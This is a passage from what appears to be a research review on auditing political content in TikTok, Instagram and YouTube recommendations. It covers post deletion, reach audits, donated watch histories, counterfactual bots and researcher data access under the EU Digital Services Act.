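| Limit on requests | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |

The Instagram coverage figure is out of date. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 per cent of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the limit to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Only 2.5 per cent of the same posts came from accounts below the current limit. The field counts are also rough. The Instagram count comes from a single post, and the TikTok count comes from a comparison that other researchers made in 2023.

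#### Politics disappears first

The losses on TikTok matter more for studies of drift because they were not random. By 4 March 2025, 79 per cent of the non-political posts were still online, but only 54 per cent of the political ones. Politics had made up about 9.7 per cent of the feed. If a researcher had rebuilt the feed from the posts that were left, its share would have been

(9.7 × 0.536) / (9.7 × 0.536 + 90.3 × 0.792) = 6.8 per cent

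The political share would have fallen by nearly a third without any change in what TikTok recommended. Researchers who collect links and download the videos months later may likewise mistake deletions for drift.

"Political" had a narrow meaning in this test. For TikTok, the language model was told to check whether a video presented or promoted the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), so the 54 per cent may describe AfD videos better than political videos in general. It is also unclear who removed the posts. Some users delete their own videos or make their accounts private, and TikTok removes some videos for breaking its rules.

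Instagram sends some fields to the browser that Meta's research interface omits. Names such as "is_quiet_post" and "sharing_friction_info" suggest that Instagram limits some posts' distribution, though Bekavac and Mayer had to guess the meanings from the names. An auditor of Reels could record these fields and count how often they appear on political and on general recommendations, which could help show whether political posts get special treatment. This count would miss posts that Instagram had demoted completely, because they would never show up in the feed.

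The terms of use also limit audits. An account that scrolls for an hour a day sees 200 to 300 posts in that time, so at one query per post, Meta's weekly limit would cover three to five days of one account's viewing. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete any video that is no longer available, so a second team may be unable to check the first team's results on the same videos.

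### An audit of reach on TikTok

Public view counts allow a more direct test for demotion. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) used them to test whether TikTok gives one side of a political dispute less reach than the other.

Before collecting any data, the researchers chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects, which were US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, a program recorded the views, likes, comments, shares and saves of 2,753 of the accounts' videos every hour, producing 556,946 rows. The researchers used votes from three language models to decide which videos were on topic. They gave each video the side of its account, so the models' errors about stance could not affect the main result. They defined reach as views per 1,000 followers.

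When the researchers treated every hourly row as an independent observation, the gap in reach on Israel and Palestine had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. But successive readings of the same video are almost identical, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98. The design effect was about 180, so the 173,050 on-topic rows were equivalent to about 960 independent ones. When the researchers randomly reassigned the accounts to sides, the gap was still statistically significant in the row-level test 95 per cent of the time.

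They then reduced each account to one value and compared the sides using Cliff's δ:

δ = P(a > b) − P(a < b)

Here a and b are the values of two randomly chosen accounts, one from each side. δ is 0 if neither side tends to score higher, and 1 if every account on the first side scores higher than every account on the second. Positive values in the table mean that the pro-Trump or pro-Israel accounts tended to score higher. The immigration group had only 11 accounts, too few to support a conclusion.

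| Subject | Accounts on each side | Reach: δ (95% interval) | Reactions per view: δ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 17 and 14 | 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.49) | −0.51 (−0.82 to −0.15) |
| Israel and Palestine | 13 and 12 | 0.06 (−0.41 to 0.51) | −0.64 (−0.94 to −0.26) |

The study found no sign that TikTok suppressed either side's reach, but it could detect only large gaps. The researchers calculated that it had a 76 to 89 per cent chance of detecting a δ of 0.6 and a 63 to 70 per cent chance of detecting 0.5. If one standard deviation in reach among accounts on the same side is a factor of three, halving one side's views would produce a δ of about 0.34, which lies inside both intervals. The study therefore makes drastic one-sided suppression unlikely, but a milder penalty could have gone unnoticed.

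#### More reactions per view

Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more reactions per view than videos from the opposing sides. The gap was largest for saves on videos about Trump and for likes and saves on videos about Israel and Palestine, while comments hardly differed. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that a more engaged audience explains the pattern better than suppression does, though they acknowledge that a platform could in principle demote videos that provoke strong reactions.

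This evidence is hard to interpret. If a ranker rewards predicted likes and shares, videos with more reactions per view should reach more people, but these did not. Watch time, which is not public, may count for more. Or TikTok may have shown the videos mostly to people who already agreed with them, which would raise reactions per view while limiting views. A hidden penalty that cancelled out the extra engagement would produce the same pattern. Ibrahim and Girmay say that only the platform's logs could separate demotion from audience behaviour.

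Like partisan skew, the null result offers little evidence about drift, because a rule that cut the reach of all political content by the same proportion would leave no gap between the sides. View totals also don't record the order in which people saw videos. The study does suggest that if TikTok reduces the reach of political content, it probably doesn't treat one side of these disputes much more harshly than the other.

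#### Comparing creators with themselves

An audit could compare politically sensitive videos with general videos from the same accounts. Guinaudeau, Guinaudeau and Subtil made a similar comparison in *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (3 November 2026). They analysed 964,000 public videos about that autumn's school blockades and street protests, with 16 billion views in total. Among creators with fewer than 50,000 followers, videos showing violence got 34 per cent fewer views than the same account's other videos, after allowing for the day of publication. For media accounts, videos showing violence got 40 per cent more.

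A uniform penalty on violent images would not produce opposite results for small creators and the media. Viewers may have gone to news outlets for footage of the clashes, or TikTok may treat the two kinds of account differently.

An auditor could use this method to compare political and non-political videos by the same creators. This would largely remove differences in account size and language, the main difficulty with the Israel and Palestine accounts, where one side was 3.6 times larger and posted mostly in Arabic. Audience preferences could still explain part of any gap, since people who follow a cook for recipes may swipe past the cook's videos about tariffs.

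The French researchers could not tell from public videos what any one person saw. Videos showing violence received 14 per cent of all views of protest videos. That could mean that violent videos made up 14 per cent of the protest videos each person watched, or that one viewer in seven watched only violent ones. To find out, the researchers had to ask TikTok users for their viewing histories.

### Watch histories from volunteers

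In the French project, a user asks TikTok for a copy of their data and uploads the file to a University of Zurich website. The site reads the file in the user's browser and lists what it would send, and the user ticks what they agree to donate. The researchers then receive a link and date for each video TikTok has shown the user since 1 January 2026. This gives them nine months of viewing before the school blockades, so they can see how each person's feed changed.

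Researchers who receive donated files don't receive the user's searches. If someone searched for blockades and their feed then filled with videos about them, the donated file would show the feed changing but not the search that probably caused it.

Donated histories can also provide rough watch times. Masood and colleagues paid 100 users an extra $15 each for their files and inferred how long they had watched most videos. Dividing the watch time by the video's length gives the fraction watched, which an auditor could use to make a bot behave more realistically. The files' lists of likes and shares were incomplete.

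#### How much politics people see

*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 624 donated histories from the two months before the German election of February 2025. On average, 5 per cent of the videos people saw were political, and about 1 per cent came from established news organisations. The political share depends on how political content is defined, as two other measurements show.

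| Source | Viewers | What counted as political | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedel and colleagues | 624 German donors, early 2025 | Videos from party, news and influencer accounts, or that mention a party | 5% |
| Stuttgarter Zeitung | 681 donors to the same project | Videos with a political hashtag | 3.7% |
| Greenfield and colleagues | 366 American adults, 2023 | Whatever the viewer considered political | 16.85% |

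The newspaper Stuttgarter Zeitung was a partner in the German project. The American figure comes from *What's Political on TikTok?* (Greenfield, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which participants scrolled through their own For You pages and labelled at least 40 videos each. They called 5.8 per cent of the videos explicitly political and 9.9 per cent implicitly political, for example because of what a video implied about race or gender. The explicit share is close to the German figures, so the American study's broader definition probably accounts for most of the gap.

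The definition of political content affects the estimate of retention. If, for example, 20 per cent of the videos at depth 1 after political seeds are political, retention is (20 − 5) / 95 = 16 per cent with a base rate of 5 per cent, but 4 per cent with a base rate of 16.85 per cent. An auditor therefore has to apply the same definition to the chains and to the base rate.

A donated history also differs from the average feed because TikTok has already adapted it to the donor. It shows how much political content real people see, but measuring retention in a fresh session requires the share that TikTok shows to a new user.

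Even so, real users' feeds share many videos. The labels in the American study covered 11,312 different videos, and 37 per cent of the labels were for videos that more than one participant had seen. This fits the idea that the platform has a common stock of popular videos that a chain can return to.

#### Who donates and what the files miss

People who donate their data differ from other users. *TikTok Users’ Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election* (Bruns, 2025) reports that the German project recruited volunteers through media coverage and offered them feedback on their own viewing. Only 688 of the 981 donations it received contained a watch history, partly because TikTok changed the file format during the study.

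According to Stuttgarter Zeitung, about 80 per cent of the donors voted for the Greens or the Left Party, which together won only about a fifth of the national vote. Most donors were women, aged 20 to 30, and well educated. Many reported a strong interest in politics, so the 5 per cent figure probably overstates how much political content an ordinary user sees. But men saw political videos twice as often as women did, so having few men in the sample lowers the figure. Researchers can reweight a sample by party or gender, but not by willingness to share data, because they know nothing about the people who declined.

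A donated file contains links to videos, so researchers can only label the ones that haven't been deleted. If political videos disappear as quickly as they did in Bekavac and Mayer's test, the measured share of political videos will be too low.

The larger problem is that a donated history doesn't show what the same person would have seen if they or the feed had behaved differently. Wedel and colleagues found that most of the political content people saw matched their stated preferences, and found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme content. A feed that only follows its users' choices would produce this match, but so would one that guesses a user's politics early and then withholds other political content.

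When political content becomes less common in data donors' feeds after they watch a political video, an auditor can't tell whether the platform reduced it on its own or because the donors lost interest.

### Counterfactual bots

Sock puppets can supply the missing comparison if they start from real users' watch histories. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) did this for long YouTube videos in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

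1. **Choose real histories.** The market research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers extracted sequences of 120 consecutive YouTube videos and scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. They chose 125 sequences, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers who watched a lot of far-right videos.
2. **Replay the first half.** Four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, each for half as long as the real person had. YouTube therefore had the same evidence about all four.
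3. **Separate the bots.** The control bot continued with the 60 videos that the person had actually watched next. The second bot always took the top suggestion beside the video, the third picked at random from the first 30 suggestions, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.
4. **Compare the second halves.** The researchers subtracted the average partisanship of each rule-following bot's videos from that of the control bot's videos. A positive difference means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied.

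They ran the experiment about 2.6 times per history, because identical bots still get different recommendations. In total this gave 1,304 sequences.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than real people did. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a viewer's history. It did not change as the bots moved through the sequence. The researchers conclude that viewers' own preferences matter most and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

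A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar suggestions after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage until the end of the 90-video test. Starting with 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

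As with "drift" in the Shorts audits, "moderating" may describe a general effect rather than a specific response to extreme politics. A recommender that draws every viewer back towards its average would also make a far-right viewer's recommendations more centrist, even with no rule about extreme politics. The experiment shows that recommendations were less partisan than the person's own choices, but not why. The control also reflects YouTube's influence, since some of the videos that the real person watched in 2022 were presumably recommendations.

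Other limits affect the result more than the method. The histories cover only desktop computers, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and about a fifth of the videos had no partisanship score.

#### Adapting the method to short video

Viewers of a short-video feed don't pick the next video, so the control bot would have to copy the donor's watching habits, for example by finishing most clips about elections and skipping most clips about cars. The counterfactual bot would watch the same fraction of every clip.

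To test whether a platform treats political content differently, a researcher would need donors with a strong interest in politics and others with an equally strong interest in another subject, such as sailing. Bots would replay each donor's history and then stop favouring the donor's subject. If political videos then declined faster in the feeds than sailing videos, after correction for base rates, the donors' later choices could not explain the difference, because the bots were no longer imitating them. A smaller supply of political videos still could, so the two subjects would also need a similar supply of videos.

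Replaying the histories is the hard part. A bot can open each video in a donated history from its link, but the platform may not treat this like viewing in the feed. The cloning method of Kaplan and colleagues, which resends viewing records to TikTok, would imitate viewing in the feed more closely. Researchers would also have to replay the histories quickly. If nearly half of the political videos had disappeared within weeks, a late replay would train the political bots on a weaker interest in politics than their donors had. Finally, donors would have to agree to this use of their histories.

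#### Feeds with personalisation turned off

Where a platform also offers a chronological feed, it can serve as a counterfactual for the algorithmic one. For *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 806 American Twitter users each supplied their algorithmic and chronological feeds from the same moment in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility in the algorithmic feed, but the advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner. Accounts that posted more political content lost visibility.

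European auditors could try something similar with short videos. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A feed without profiling is probably the closest thing to an official average feed. An auditor could record it alongside a personalised feed to estimate the base rate of political content that day, provided that turning off profiling doesn't also change other ranking rules.

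### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month, including TikTok and the large services of Google and Meta. These companies must give researchers access to data, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

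Article 40 provides two routes. Under paragraph 12, researchers apply to the platforms for publicly accessible data, and the companies mostly comply by offering research interfaces like those Bekavac and Mayer tested. Under paragraph 4, researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data, which could include logs of what people saw. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the purpose of access is to study systemic risk in the EU and assess measures to reduce it.

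By September 2026, no regulator had approved an application for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Regulators ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, be free of commercial interests, plan how to protect the data, and apply separately for each platform, though they need not be based in the EU.

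Bekavac and Mayer report that X was fined €120 million for failing to give researchers sufficient access to public data, and that the Commission had preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach of the rules on public data.

A study of whether feeds drop political content seems to qualify. Peers lists negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes among the systemic risks that platforms must assess. But the law concerns risks in the EU, so researchers probably couldn't use it to get the logs for a US presidential election or for the American sessions in the Shorts audits.

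The most useful data to request from a platform would be a random sample of ranking decisions, with the platform's predicted engagement for each video, its label as political or not, and any later adjustment to its score. A researcher could then compare political and non-political videos with the same predicted engagement. If the political ones consistently ranked lower, the platform would be demoting them. If they ranked the same, but political videos had lower predictions on average, audience behaviour would be the more likely cause of their lower reach, unless past demotion had distorted the data used to train the prediction system.

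Randomised tests run by the companies would help too. Twitter staff and academics assigned about two million users to a chronological feed and found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Weller says that researchers have asked for data from the platforms' constant tests of new features. A test that switched off a rule about political content for a random group of users would directly measure the rule's effect.

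### From exposure to effect

Logs could show how a feed changed people's viewing, but not how that viewing affected them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied those effects in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using four experiments with almost 9,000 participants. They built a website that resembled YouTube and offered real videos on two political issues. Some participants chose from balanced recommendations and others from slanted ones. The researchers recorded 31,000 interactions with the site and measured participants' opinions on policy.

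More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims that algorithms polarise people now bears the burden of proof, but they cannot rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users. Similarly, Ibrahim and Girmay note that in experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, switching people to a chronological feed substantially changed what they saw but had little effect on their attitudes.

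The website experiments varied which side people heard from, whereas drift on Shorts affects how much politics they see. A person whose feed replaces election coverage with comedy may keep the same opinions but know less about the candidates or be less likely to vote. To test this, researchers would have to vary the share of politics in people's feeds for months and then measure political knowledge and turnout.
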